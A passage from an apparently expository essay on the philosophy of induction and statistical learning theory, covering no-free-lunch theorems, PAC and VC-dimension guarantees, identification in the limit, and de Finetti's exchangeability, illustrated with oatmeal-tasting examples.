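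One argument for giving every labelling equal weight is that only these weights do not depend on vocabulary. Giving equal weight to each possible *number* of tasty kinds does depend on it. Suppose we invent a word that means "tasty" for hot bowls and "not tasty" for cold ones. If all eight kinds are tasty, the new word applies to only four of them, so this labelling gets a different weight when we count by the new word. But treating every vocabulary alike also prevents learning, because each bowl's label must then be an independent toss of a fair coin.

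Gerhard Schurz, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite, makes a stronger criticism by considering infinite sequences. If every outcome is an independent toss of a fair coin, then with probability 1 the sequence follows no pattern that a computer could generate, and each of the two symbols makes up half of it in the long run. A person who held these probabilities would be certain, before seeing any data, that the world was irregular.

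### Who has to justify the weights?

A more general formula helps to separate what is in dispute from what isn't. Let *P*(*f*) be the probability that *f* is the true labelling, and let *e*(*A*, *f*) be learner *A*'s expected off-training-set error if it is. Then the learner's overall expected error is

*E*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*f*) · *e*(*A*, *f*),

where the sum runs over all labellings. Wolpert describes this in terms of alignment. A learner does well if the labellings on which it makes few errors are also the likely ones. The no-free-lunch theorem is the fact that the plain sum of *e*(*A*, *f*), without the probabilities, is the same for every learner.

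Wolpert says that he uses equal weights as a mathematical tool and does not claim that they describe the world. His main reply to the objection is that unequal weights do not by themselves help anyone choose a learner. Someone who knows only that the world is not uniformly random cannot tell whether it favours cross-validation or anti-cross-validation. Averaging over all possible sets of weights makes the weights equal again, because no labelling is special in that average and each one has an average probability of 1/256. In 1996 he concluded that people who use a particular learner have no formal justification for using it unless they can show that the true probabilities favour it.

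Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that averaging evenly over all sets of weights makes the same assumption one level up, and needs justification for the same reason. They also think Wolpert's critics concede too much to him. Rao and her colleagues, for instance, conjectured that our world has strong regularities. This is a claim about the true probabilities, so by making it they accepted the burden of justification he had put on them. If Wolpert wants to say that all learners are equivalent, they argue, he should justify the weights behind that claim.

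It is unclear what the probabilities of learning situations would represent. Wolpert treats them as objective facts that someone could in principle calculate from the laws of physics and human psychology. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see little reason to believe that learning situations come from an objective distribution, let alone a uniform one.

This counter-reply succeeds against the claim that all learners are equivalent, but Wolpert also made a more modest claim in 1992. He argued that since we cannot rule out a patternless universe by pure reasoning, pure reasoning cannot tell us how to generalise. That only needs such a universe to be possible, so it survives the objection about weights. It is also very close to what Hume had already said about bread. (Section 1 mentioned evidence that real datasets are much more compressible than random ones, which is a good reason to think that actual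 tasks are not like coin tosses, but it is not pure reasoning.)

### Failures that need no average

Other no-free-lunch results do not weight situations at all. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald summarise them, for any learner there is a situation in which it does badly and some other learner does well. The other learner's success shows that it was possible to do well in that situation.

A textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David (2014) gives a version of the theorem for i.i.d. error, which is measured on cases drawn from the same distribution as the training examples. If a learner sees no more examples than half the number of possible cases, then there is a situation in which its expected error is at least 1/4, although another learner has an error of 0. To see why, suppose a kitchen chooses at random among eight kinds of bowl each morning, each kind has one of two labels, and the learner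 tastes four bowls. At least four kinds remain untasted, so the next bowl is of an untasted kind with probability at least 1/2. Averaged over all possible labellings, the learner is wrong about such a bowl half the time, so its average error is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Its expected error must therefore be at least 1/4 for at least one labelling. A rule that always outputs that labelling, whatever the data, makes no errors there. The proof weights all labellings equally, but such a labelling exists however likely it is to occur.

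The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved an earlier result in 1963, as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. Putnam thought that such a method should eventually detect every pattern a computer could generate, and that a computer should be able to carry it out. He showed that no method can do both. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short version of the proof:

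1. Take any computable predictor that gives a probability for the next symbol, 0 or 1, based on the symbols so far.
2. Before each symbol, compute the predictor's probabilities and choose a symbol to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2.
3. Add that symbol to the sequence and repeat.

A computer can generate the resulting sequence, since it only has to run the predictor. But the predictor never gives the correct symbol a probability above 1/2, so it never converges on the right answer. Another predictor that contains the program for the sequence is right every time.

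For example, suppose the predictor uses Laplace's rule from section 1, so its probability of a 1 is (number of 1s + 1)/(number of symbols + 2). This starts at 1/2, so either symbol is allowed, and we choose 0. The probability of a 1 then falls to 1/3, so we choose 1. It returns to 1/2 and we choose 0 again, after which it is 2/5 and we choose 1. If we always choose 0 in a tie, the sequence alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. The pattern is simple, but the predictor's probability for each symbol approaches 1/2.

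Anyone who knows the predictor's rule can write out Putnam's sequence in advance, whereas the opponent in section 1 reads each prediction and then supplies the other symbol. If we then replace the predictor with a better one, Putnam's sequence stays the same and the better predictor succeeds. By the test in section 1, the fault is therefore in the predictor and not in a reactive environment.

### Evil twins and better rivals

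Putnam's argument gives, for each predictor, one sequence on which that predictor fails. Belot's *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) compares the set of all sequences on which a learner succeeds with the set on which it fails. Belot's learners predict the next symbol outright, and they *learn* a sequence if they make only finitely many mistakes on it.

By this standard, every learner fails on far more sequences than it learns. After a learner's last mistake, the rest of the sequence is exactly what the learner predicts. The symbols up to that point therefore determine everything that follows, so a learner can learn at most one sequence for each finite string of symbols. We can put all the finite strings in a numbered list, so we can do the same with the sequences the learner learns. No such list can contain every infinite sequence, so the sequences on which the learner fails form a larger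 infinity.

A more lenient standard lets the learner keep making mistakes forever, as long as the share of its predictions that are wrong shrinks to zero. Belot shows that successes are still rare, in a sense he explains with a game. Two players take turns adding symbols to a growing sequence, as many as they like each time. One wants the learner to succeed and the other wants it to fail. On each turn, the player who wants it to fail can keep adding symbols that the learner gets wrong until at least half of its predictions so far have been mistakes. The share of mistakes then never shrinks to zero, whatever the other player does.

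Belot's "evil twin" theorem is that for every learner there is another that learns none of the sequences the first one learns. The twin makes the opposite prediction every time, so if a learner is always right from some point on, its twin is always wrong from that point on. The repeater and the reverser are each other's evil twins, except on the first prediction, when there is nothing to repeat or reverse.

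The sequences on which a learner is eventually always wrong are exactly those that its twin learns, so one could list them too. Complete failure is therefore as rare as complete success. On most of the sequences it fails to learn, a learner keeps making some correct predictions. On the tosses of a fair coin, for instance, a learner and its twin are each wrong about half the time, so neither learns the sequence or does worse than chance.

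His "better but no best" theorem is that for every learner there is another that learns all the same sequences and at least one more. Given a learner *A* and a sequence *s* that *A* does not learn, we can construct a better learner *B* that starts by copying *A*'s predictions. Each time *B* makes a mistake, it switches between copying *A* and predicting the next symbol of *s*. If the true sequence is *s*, *B* makes no more mistakes once it switches to *s*. If the true sequence is one that *A* learns, *B* eventually either stays with *s* without further mistakes or is using *A* after *A*'s last mistake. The same construction then gives a learner better than *B*, and so on. Belot quotes Putnam's conclusion that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine".

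Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that this contradicts the claim that all learners are equivalent. In this setting, *B* is better than *A* because it learns everything that *A* does and more, and this holds without any assumption about which sequences are likely.

### Justification relative to a class of patterns

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that learning theory can give reasons to prefer some methods over others even if every learner has the same average error. They argue that the theorems concern fixed functions from data to predictions, and a standard method becomes such a function only when its user supplies a hypothesis class. *Empirical risk minimisation*, for example, chooses the hypothesis in the class that makes the fewest errors on the training data, so using a different class gives a different learner.

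Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore ask whether the method makes good use of whatever class the user gives it. Under i.i.d. sampling, and with enough examples for the size of the class, empirical risk minimisation has an expected error close to that of the best pattern in the class. (Section 4 gives the sample sizes.) By the same mathematics, a method that chooses the pattern with the *most* training errors has an expected error close to that of the worst pattern. Similarly, cross-validation performs close to the best method on its list, while anti-cross-validation performs close to the worst. Nobody has found a comparable condition under which the reversed methods are better, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it very unlikely that anyone will.

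This seems to contradict the theorem, since a guarantee that holds for every labelling should also hold on average. The difference between i.i.d. and off-training-set error is large with eight kinds of bowl, but it is too small to explain the apparent contradiction when there are many more kinds. Suppose a bowl has 40 yes-or-no features, which gives about a trillion kinds, all equally likely. Even with a million training examples, the two expected errors differ by less than one in a million.

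With random labels, there is almost no difference between the best and the worst pattern. If somebody labels a trillion kinds of bowl by tossing coins, the error of "hot bowls are tasty" will typically differ from 1/2 by only about one part in two million, and the same goes for "cold bowls are tasty". A million examples are far too few to reveal a difference that small, so cross-validation picks the better of the two barely more often than a coin toss would. Either choice still satisfies the guarantee, which is only that the error will be close to the best available. The theorem and the guarantee are both true, and cross-validation is worth using only if the candidates include a good pattern.

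Wolpert also objects that guarantees of this kind hold the true pattern fixed and average over the data that the learner might have seen, whereas in practice we know the data and not the pattern. He argues that without an assumption about which patterns are likely, we cannot use such a guarantee to infer the expected error given the actual data, however many possible cases there are. He seems to be right, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not need to deny it. They recommend a method only if its user has reason to believe in her hypothesis class, so they have moved the assumption from the method to the class.

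That leaves the class itself without a justification. The guarantee for empirical risk minimisation also depends on i.i.d. sampling, which is a strong form of Hume's assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit both points. They find some comfort in the philosopher Elliott Sober's argument that Hume wrongly moved from "every inductive inference needs some assumption" to "there is some assumption that every inductive inference needs". If Sober is right, an engineer who predicts the taste of oatmeal has to defend her assumptions about oatmeal, but not a principle about all of nature. But she learned about oatmeal from experience too, so her assumptions rest on earlier inductions with assumptions of their own. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not claim to have stopped this regress. They conclude that the remaining problem is the old problem of induction,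 and that the no-free-lunch theorems do not deepen it.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's account also fits neural networks less well than some other learners. A network with enough parameters can represent almost any continuous pattern, so its hypothesis class excludes very little. They noted in 2021 that much of the inductive bias must then come from the training procedure, so one cannot separate the method from its bias in the way their argument requires.

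### Can a learner fail in every situation?

A learner that did worse than chance in every possible situation would also do worse than chance on average. But every learner's average over all situations is exactly 1/2, which is chance, so no such learner exists, even among randomised learners. This argument does not require all situations to be equally likely. It weights them equally only to compute the average, so the objection that equal weights describe a world without patterns does not affect it.

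Over any number of mornings, a deterministic learner makes only correct predictions in exactly one history, where every bowl turns out as it predicts, and only wrong predictions in exactly one other, where every bowl turns out the opposite way. For the reverser over three mornings, these histories are TNT and NNN. For the repeater, they are TTT and NTN. An anti-inductive rule therefore does not fail in more histories than an ordinary rule does.

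The count also limits how common systematic failure can be. Over 100 mornings, any deterministic learner makes more than 60 wrong predictions in fewer than 2% of the possible histories, and more than 60 right ones in an equally small share. Any class of histories in which a learner always does much worse than chance must therefore be a small fraction of all possible histories, and so must any class in which it always does much better.

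## When learning is guaranteed to approach the truth

A learner can do much better than chance in only a small share of all possible situations, but we can often identify those situations in advance. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant gave guarantees about learning their standard form, *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. "Approximately correct" means that the learner's error is at most some small number ε. "Probably" means that the learner achieves this with probability at least 1 − δ. We cannot ask for certainty, because a kitchen that picks bowls at random could serve the same bowl every morning, and the learner would then see no examples of the others.

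### Three hundred and seventy bowls

Suppose a bowl of oatmeal has 20 yes-or-no features (hot, salted, lumpy and so on), so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 kinds of bowl. The learner assumes that a bowl is tasty exactly when it has every feature on some fixed list. Each feature is either on the list or off it, so there are also 2²⁰ possible lists. These lists form the hypothesis class *H*, and one of them is true. The kitchen samples bowls i.i.d., and the learner may pick any list that fits all the bowls it has tasted.

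We can work out how many bowls it needs to taste.

1. Call a list *bad* if its error is more than ε. A random bowl contradicts a bad list with probability more than ε, so the list survives *n* independent bowls with probability less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−ε*n*).
2. There are at most |*H*| bad lists. The probability that at least one of them survives is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, which is at most |*H*| · e^(−ε*n*).
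3. To keep this below δ, we need

*n* ≥ (ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For an error of 0.05 and a failure probability of 0.01, the right-hand side is (13.86 + 4.61)/0.05 = 369.4, so 370 bowls are enough. That is fewer than one in 2,800 of the possible kinds. Because the formula uses the logarithm of |*H*|, doubling the number of hypotheses adds only 14 bowls. Halving the permitted error roughly doubles the number of bowls, to 739.

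When no bad list has survived, the learner cannot pick one, however it chooses among the lists that fit. A learner in this kitchen that fits its data therefore cannot fail systematically. Even if an engineer programmed it to choose the most misleading list still available, its error would be at most 5%, with 99% probability.

The result holds whichever list is true and however often the kitchen serves each kind of bowl. But the 5% is a share of the bowls the kitchen serves, so the learner may be wrong about every bowl of a rare kind.

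### Infinite classes

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) gives a general definition of learnability that does not require the truth to be in the hypothesis class. A class *H* is learnable if some method, given enough i.i.d. examples, returns a hypothesis whose error is within ε of the lowest in *H* with probability at least 1 − δ, for any ε and δ above zero. The number of examples needed can depend on ε and δ, but not on the distribution the examples come from.

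Empirical risk minimisation, which picks a hypothesis with the fewest training errors, learns every finite class in this sense. Sterkenburg and Grünwald prove that, with *n* training examples, its expected error exceeds that of the best hypothesis in the class by at most √(ln |*H*| / 2*n*). For 2²⁰ hypotheses, this bound guarantees an excess of at most 0.05 with 2,773 examples. The known guarantee therefore requires several times as many examples without the assumption that one of the lists is exactly right.

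Counting hypotheses doesn't help when there are infinitely many, as with "bowls hotter than *c* degrees are tasty" for every number *c*. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis replaced the count with a measure of how flexibly a class of hypotheses can label bowls. A class *shatters* a set of bowls if, for every way of labelling them, some hypothesis in the class gives that labelling. The *VC dimension* of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters sets of every size.

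The temperature rules shatter any single bowl, since a low *c* labels it tasty and a high *c* does not. They cannot shatter two bowls, because no rule labels the cooler one tasty and the hotter one not. Their VC dimension is therefore 1, although there are infinitely many of them. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) use the example of a shopper who judges mangoes by colour and softness. If each mango is a point on a square, the rules that divide the square with a straight line have VC dimension 3. If the dividing curve can be a polynomial of any degree, the dimension is infinite.

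The *fundamental theorem of statistical learning* connects these ideas. For problems with two labels, the following are equivalent:

- *H* has finite VC dimension.
- Some method learns *H*.
- Empirical risk minimisation learns *H*.
- *H* has *uniform convergence*, which means that on a large enough sample, with high probability, the training error of every hypothesis in *H* is close to its true error.

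A class with infinite VC dimension is not learnable, which follows from the textbook no-free-lunch theorem in section 3. For any sample size, the class shatters some set of bowls at least twice that size. If the kitchen serves only those bowls, all equally often, then by the theorem there is a labelling on which the learner's expected error is at least 1/4, even though some hypothesis in the class matches that labelling exactly.

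Sterkenburg argues that VC dimension measures simplicity, and that we have a reason to prefer simple classes because they come with better guarantees. This simplicity is a property of the whole class, not of any single hypothesis in it. VC dimension also doesn't solve Goodman's riddle. If we swap the labels that every hypothesis in a class gives to stones first examined after time *t*, the class shatters exactly the same sets as before. A class stated in terms of green therefore has the same VC dimension as its translation into grue.

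### Four ways to lose the guarantee

The argument for 370 bowls relied on four conditions: the learner's choice fits the sample, the class is small, the class contains the truth, and the new bowls come from the same source as the old ones. Each condition rules out a different kind of failure.

The first condition excludes *risk maximisation*, which picks the hypothesis with the most training errors. Suppose we add the opposite of every list to the class, which raises the required sample to 384 bowls. The opposite of the true list is wrong about every bowl, so the risk maximiser picks a hypothesis that is wrong about all 384. By the earlier argument with "right" and "wrong" swapped, there is a 99% probability that its error on new bowls is at least 95%. This is systematic failure in the full sense, and we can describe the situations where it occurs without mentioning the learner's mistakes,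 as all i.i.d. kitchens in which one of the lists is true. But the failure is easy to notice, because under uniform convergence a hypothesis that does badly on new cases almost certainly did badly on the training data too.

That is no longer so if the class is too rich. Let it contain every possible labelling of the 1,048,576 kinds. The formula now requires about 14.5 million bowls, nearly 14 times as many as there are kinds. Consider a learner that has tasted 370 bowls and found a list that fits them. It uses the list for the kinds it has tasted and reverses the list's answer for all the others. This learner makes no training errors, so it counts as an empirical risk minimiser for the larger class. But with probability 99% the list is right about at least 95% of bowls, so if the kitchen serves all kinds equally often, the learner is wrong about at least 94.9% of them. Nobody could tell from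 its training error that anything was amiss. Sterkenburg and his co-authors note that modern neural networks also have classes too large for these bounds to be of any use. (Such networks often generalise well anyway, for reasons that section 8 discusses.)

If the truth lies outside the class, risk minimisation can only approach the best hypothesis in the class, which may be poor. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the error of that best hypothesis the *approximation error*, and the learner's additional error the *estimation error*. More data reduces only the estimation error. However, if a learnable class contains both a hypothesis and its opposite, one of them is wrong at most half the time, so risk minimisation cannot end up much worse than chance.

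In practice, however, minimising the number of mistakes is often too hard to compute, and engineers minimise a substitute that is easier to handle. The limit then disappears. Suppose a learner scores each bowl by multiplying a weight *w* by the number of degrees by which the bowl is warmer than lukewarm. It predicts "tasty" if the score is positive and "not tasty" if it is negative. The kitchen serves these bowls:

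| Temperature compared with lukewarm | Share of bowls | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 degree warmer | 45% | tasty |
| 1 degree cooler | 45% | not tasty |
| 20 degrees warmer | 5% | not tasty |
| 20 degrees cooler | 5% | tasty |

Any positive *w* gives an error of 10% and any negative *w* gives an error of 90%. Now suppose the engineer minimises the squared difference between the score and a target, which is 1 for tasty bowls and −1 for the others. With plenty of data, the best weight is

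*w* = (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20) / (0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 20²) = −1.1/40.9 ≈ −0.027.

This is negative, so the learner is wrong about 90% of bowls. The few extreme bowls determine the result because a change in *w* moves their scores 20 times as far. With more data, the learner becomes more likely to settle on the worse rule.

Loog and Viering (2022), in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, describe a stronger result of this kind, in which linear classifiers that minimise any of a wide family of substitutes for the error converge to the worst rule in their class, with an error as close to 1 as one likes. They say two conditions are essential for this: the class lacks the truth, and the learner minimises something other than the error we care about. They accept that the known examples are rather artificial, but point out that nobody has shown that such failures don't happen with real data.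 This seems a fair reply, since both conditions are common.

The last condition is that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. In *Statistical Learning Theory*, von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) treat a large collection of digits in many people's handwriting as close enough to an independent sample of all handwritten digits. They contrast this with drug discovery, where chemists have tested only a few compounds, selected carefully because tests are expensive, so the labelled compounds are not a representative sample of any larger set of compounds.

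Goodman's emerald example violates the same condition. If the class contains only the hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", the formula shows that 106 emeralds are enough for an error of at most 5% with probability 99%. The guarantee holds, but only for emeralds from the distribution that supplied the sample, which includes none examined after *t*. Both hypotheses are always right on that distribution, but on later emeralds one is always right and the other always wrong.

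The riddle would be an easy learning problem if each emerald in the sample had an even chance of coming from after *t*. Each one would then have an even chance of refuting the false hypothesis, which would survive seven emeralds with probability 1/128. The only problem in the riddle is how the emeralds are sampled, since the hypothesis class is tiny and contains the truth, and the learner fits its data perfectly.

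### Learning without choosing a class

Some learners approach the best possible error without starting from a small class. The *k-nearest-neighbour* rule labels a new bowl by majority vote among the *k* most similar bowls already tasted. In 1977 the statistician Charles Stone proved that this rule is *universally consistent*, meaning that under i.i.d. sampling from any distribution, its expected error approaches the lowest error achievable by someone who knew the distribution.

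*Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension* (2020) states the theorem for cases with a fixed, finite number of numerical features. The theorem requires *k* to grow without limit as the number of examples *n* grows, while *k*/*n* shrinks to zero. Setting *k* to about √*n* meets both requirements. To see why *k* must grow, suppose every bowl has an 80% chance of being tasty, whatever its features. Always predicting "tasty" gives an error of 0.2, the best possible. A learner that copies its single nearest neighbour has an error of 0.32 however much data it has, no better than the repeater in section 1. A majority vote among many neighbours brings the error down to 0.2. *k*/*n* must shrink so that the neighbours are similar to the new bowl. If *k* were always half of *n*, the vote would include half of all the bowls tasted.

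Stone's theorem gives no limit on how long this takes, and no theorem this general could. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) cites a result from a 1996 textbook by Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi. For any learner and any schedule of errors that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is an i.i.d. situation in which zero error is possible but the learner's expected error falls more slowly than the schedule.

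The bowls with 40 features from section 3 show how this can happen. If somebody labels the trillion or so kinds of bowl by tossing a coin for each, no learner can expect to do much better than chance until it has sampled a good share of them. At one random bowl a day, sampling half would take about two billion years. Nearest neighbours will eventually succeed, but too late to be of practical use.

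A universally consistent learner can also do worse than chance for as long as we like. For example, a learner could reverse the nearest-neighbour rule's predictions until it has seen a trillion examples, then follow the rule normally. It would still be universally consistent, because consistency depends only on what happens in the limit. But until the trillionth example, it would do worse than chance wherever the ordinary rule would do better than chance. We could exclude such learners by requiring that the expected error never rise as the sample grows. Loog and Viering report that universally consistent learners with this property exist, contrary to a conjecture in the 1996 textbook. If a learner with this property tossed a coin before it had any data, its expected error would never be above 1/2 in any i.i.d. situation.

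### A last mistake

All these guarantees rely on random sampling. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proposed a standard that does not require it, called *identification in the limit*. The learner sees an endless series of examples and names a hypothesis after each one. It succeeds if, after some point, it always names the correct hypothesis. The learner need not know when it has reached that point.

If we can put the hypotheses in a numbered list, a learner can do well by this standard if it always uses the first hypothesis that fits everything so far. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least one hypothesis, so if the truth is number *k*, the learner makes at most *k* − 1 mistakes. This limit holds even if an opponent chooses the order of the examples, as long as the truth stays fixed.

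Lu (2023), in *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?*, determined exactly which classes allow a learner to make only finitely many wrong predictions, with a limit that depends on the true hypothesis but not on the order of the examples. The condition uses the *Littlestone dimension* of a class, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on even the best learner. The opponent chooses each case, hears the learner's prediction, and then announces the label, but some hypothesis in the class must fit all the labels so far. Lu proved that such a limit exists if and only if we can divide the class into a numbered list of smaller classes, each with a finite Littlestone dimension. A single hypothesis has dimension 0, so every class whose hypotheses we can list qualifies, as do some classes too large to list.

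Lu's learner lists the smaller classes and runs the best method for each one in parallel. At every step it follows the method whose number of mistakes so far plus position on the list is lowest. If the truth is in the fifth class, and that class has dimension 3, the learner makes at most (3 + 5)² = 64 mistakes. Lu also proved that the condition stays the same if the examples are i.i.d., so random sampling makes no further classes learnable in this sense.

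Neither this standard nor PAC learning implies the other:

| Hypothesis class | VC dimension | PAC learnable? | Finitely many mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tasty above *c* degrees", with *c* and all temperatures whole numbers | 1 | yes | yes |
| "Tasty above *c* degrees", with *c* any real number in a range | 1 | yes | no |
| All 0–1 sequences that a computer could generate | infinite | no | yes |
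| All infinite 0–1 sequences | infinite | no | no |

In the second row, if a learner places its threshold halfway between the hottest bowl that was not tasty and the coolest bowl that was, its error shrinks towards zero but never quite reaches it. If temperatures are random and evenly spread, the learner makes, on average, roughly seven mistakes in the first million bowls, another seven by the trillionth, and another seven with each further millionfold increase.

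The third row is consistent with Putnam's proof in section 3 that no computable predictor can detect every computable pattern, because the learner in this row is not computable. It works through a list of exactly those programs that keep producing symbols forever, which no program can do. Lu leaves to future work the question of which classes a computer could learn in this way.

The order of the list is an inductive bias, and a bad order can mislead the learner for a long time. Suppose the first billion hypotheses are "0s from the start", "a single 1, then 0s forever", "two 1s, then 0s forever", and so on, with every other computable sequence somewhere after them. If the true sequence is all 1s, then for the first billion predictions the first hypothesis that fits the data predicts that the next digit is 0, so the learner behaves exactly like the reverser and is wrong every time. The errors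 must eventually stop, because "1s forever" has a definite place on the list and the learner will reach it.

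## Can a coherent Bayesian expect the opposite of what it has seen?

A Bayesian learner uses all its hypotheses at once, instead of working down a list one at a time. Its *prior* gives each hypothesis a probability before any data arrive. The learner then multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, and rescales the results so that they add to 1. It predicts by averaging the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by these new probabilities.

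Such a learner is *coherent* if its probabilities obey the usual rules. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti defended those rules with an argument about betting. Wakker (2013), in *Decision-Principles to Justify Carnap's Updating Method and to Suggest Corrections of Probability Judgments*, summarises it as the requirement that nobody should be able to combine bets at your odds into a sure loss for you. Coherence constrains only how probabilities fit together, and it allows a learner to expect a 0 after a run of 1s, although one further assumption almost rules this out.

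### When order makes no difference

The assumption is *exchangeability*. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2008) defines observations as exchangeable if, for any collection of values, every ordering is equally likely. For three mornings of oatmeal, this means that TTN, TNT and NTT have the same probability. An infinite sequence is exchangeable if its first *n* observations are exchangeable for every *n*.

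Exchangeable observations need not be independent. Suppose somebody picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One coin comes up 1 on 20% of tosses and the other on 80%. All orderings of the same results are equally likely, but a first 1 makes it more likely that the coin is the 80% one, and so makes a second 1 more likely.

De Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence of 0s and 1s is like this example, except that there may be more than two coins. Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, gives the formula. If the first *n* symbols include *h* 1s, the probability of that exact sequence is

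∫ θʰ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ dμ(θ),

where θ is a coin's chance of giving 1 and μ is a prior over the possible values of θ. The learner need not believe that any coin exists. If its probabilities ignore order, they are the same as those of somebody who believes in a coin of unknown bias.

### Why a 1 never counts against another 1

De Finetti's theorem leads to the *principle of instantial relevance*: observing a 1 never lowers the probability of another 1. Hill and Paris (2013), in *The Counterpart Principle of Analogical Support by Structural Similarity*, attribute this result to Haim Gaifman. Kließ and Paris (2018), in *Predicate Exchangeability and Language Invariance in Pure Inductive Logic*, credit Gaifman and J. Humburg with first showing how useful theorems like de Finetti's are in inductive logic.

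The proof is short. Write E for an average over the prior μ.

1. The probability that the first symbol is 1 is E[θ].
2. The probability that the first two symbols are both 1 is E[θ²].
3. The probability of a second 1 given a first is therefore E[θ²]/E[θ].
4. This exceeds E[θ] by (E[θ²] − E[θ]²)/E[θ]. The top of that fraction is the variance of θ, which cannot be negative.

With the two coins above, E[θ] is 0.5 and E[θ²] is (0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 0.34, so a first 1 raises the chance of a second from 0.5 to 0.68. The same proof works after any record, with the updated weights in place of the prior. The probability stays the same only if the variance is zero, meaning the learner is already certain of θ.

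So a learner that ignores order and sets no limit on the length of the sequence cannot be anti-inductive about frequencies. It can still be wrong most of the time if its prior excludes the true frequency. If the prior allows only coins with θ = 0.1 or θ = 0.3, each 1 raises the learner's probability of another, but never above 0.3. It will always predict 0, and if the true θ is 0.8, it will be wrong about 80% of the time. If the prior excludes no range of frequencies, the learner's predictions approach the observed frequency. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) presents de Finetti's theorem as a solution to Hume's problem for that reason.

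That seems too generous, because Hume could ask why anybody should ignore order. Carnap at first thought that rationality required anyone without evidence about order to treat observations as exchangeable. De Finetti thought exchangeability was a personal judgement about the situation, and Huttegger points out that this makes the justification relative to that judgement. If you judge the observations exchangeable, you would be inconsistent not to learn from frequencies, but nothing obliges you to judge them so.

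The judgement also depends on vocabulary. Suppose a learner's probabilities for an unlimited series of emeralds are exchangeable in terms of green and blue, and a green stone before time *t* raises the probability of a green one after *t*. In Goodman's terms, the first stone is grue and a green stone after *t* is bleen, so seeing a grue stone has lowered the probability of a later grue stone. This cannot happen if the probabilities are exchangeable in terms of grue and bleen, by the principle of instantial relevance. Assuming exchangeability therefore involves choosing between the two vocabularies.

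### Laplace's rule and the urn

The best-known exchangeable learner uses Laplace's rule of succession, which section 1 applied to nine heads in a row. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, derives it from a prior on which every value of θ is equally likely. After *r* 1s in *m* trials, the chance of another 1 is

∫ θʳ⁺¹(1 − θ)ᵐ⁻ʳ dθ / ∫ θʳ(1 − θ)ᵐ⁻ʳ dθ = (*r* + 1)/(*m* + 2).

Laplace applied this rule to 1,826,213 recorded sunrises and offered odds of 1,826,214 to one on the next. The rule gives a much lower probability to a long run of further successes. After *n* successes in a row, the probability that the first *N* trials will all be successes is (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 1), so Laplace should have offered only even odds that the sun would rise on every one of the following 1,826,214 days.

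The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson, and later Carnap, arrived at a more general rule. They assumed exchangeability, and also that the probability of an outcome *i* depends only on how often it has occurred, *n*ᵢ, and on the total number of observations, *n*. (With only two outcomes, one has to assume in addition that the probability changes linearly with the count.) Unless the observations are independent, the probability of *i* must then be

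(*n*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ)/(*n* + Σ*a*),

where each outcome has a fixed parameter *a*ᵢ and Σ*a* is the sum of the parameters. Laplace's rule sets both parameters to 1. Zabell (1984), in *W. E. Johnson's "Sufficientness" Postulate*, completed Johnson's proof and showed that the parameters are either all positive or all negative.

Negative parameters describe drawing without replacement. Suppose an urn holds five red and five blue balls. The first ball is red with probability 1/2. If it is red, four of the remaining nine balls are red, so the chance that the second ball is red falls to 4/9. The rule gives the same answer if both parameters are −5, since (1 − 5)/(1 − 10) = 4/9. The table compares this with Laplace's rule.

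| Red balls drawn so far, and no blue ones | Chance of red, parameters −5 | Chance of red, Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 4/9 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 2/7 | 4/5 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| 5 | 0 | 6/7 |

The learner in the middle column is coherent and exchangeable, and it can expect the opposite of what it has seen because the sequence must end. After ten draws the urn is empty and the denominator, *n* − 10, is zero. Any negative sum of the parameters leads to such a point, which is why Zabell could show that the parameters must be positive if the sequence is infinite.

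De Finetti's formula also fails for the urn. Kerns and Székely (2006), in *Definetti's Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, showed that a finite exchangeable sequence is still a mixture of i.i.d. sequences, but that some of the weights may be negative. For the urn, E[θ] is 1/2 and E[θ²] is 1/2 × 4/9 = 2/9, so the "variance" is 2/9 − 1/4 = −1/36, which is possible only because some of the weights are negative.

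The longer the sequence, the weaker this effect has to be. Let *v* be the variance of one draw and *c* the covariance of two, which is negative when red makes red less likely. The number of reds in *N* draws has variance *Nv* + *N*(*N* − 1)*c*. Since this cannot be negative, *c* is at least −*v*/(*N* − 1). It follows that if a red ball has probability *p*, drawing one can lower the probability of another by at most (1 − *p*)/(*N* − 1). The urn reaches this limit exactly, with a fall of 1/18. With a thousand draws the limit is about 0.0005, and with no end to the draws it is zero. (Hill and Paris wrote that they knew of no elementary proof of instantial relevance. This argument seems to be one, since it does not use de Finetti's theorem.)

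### When the gambler is right

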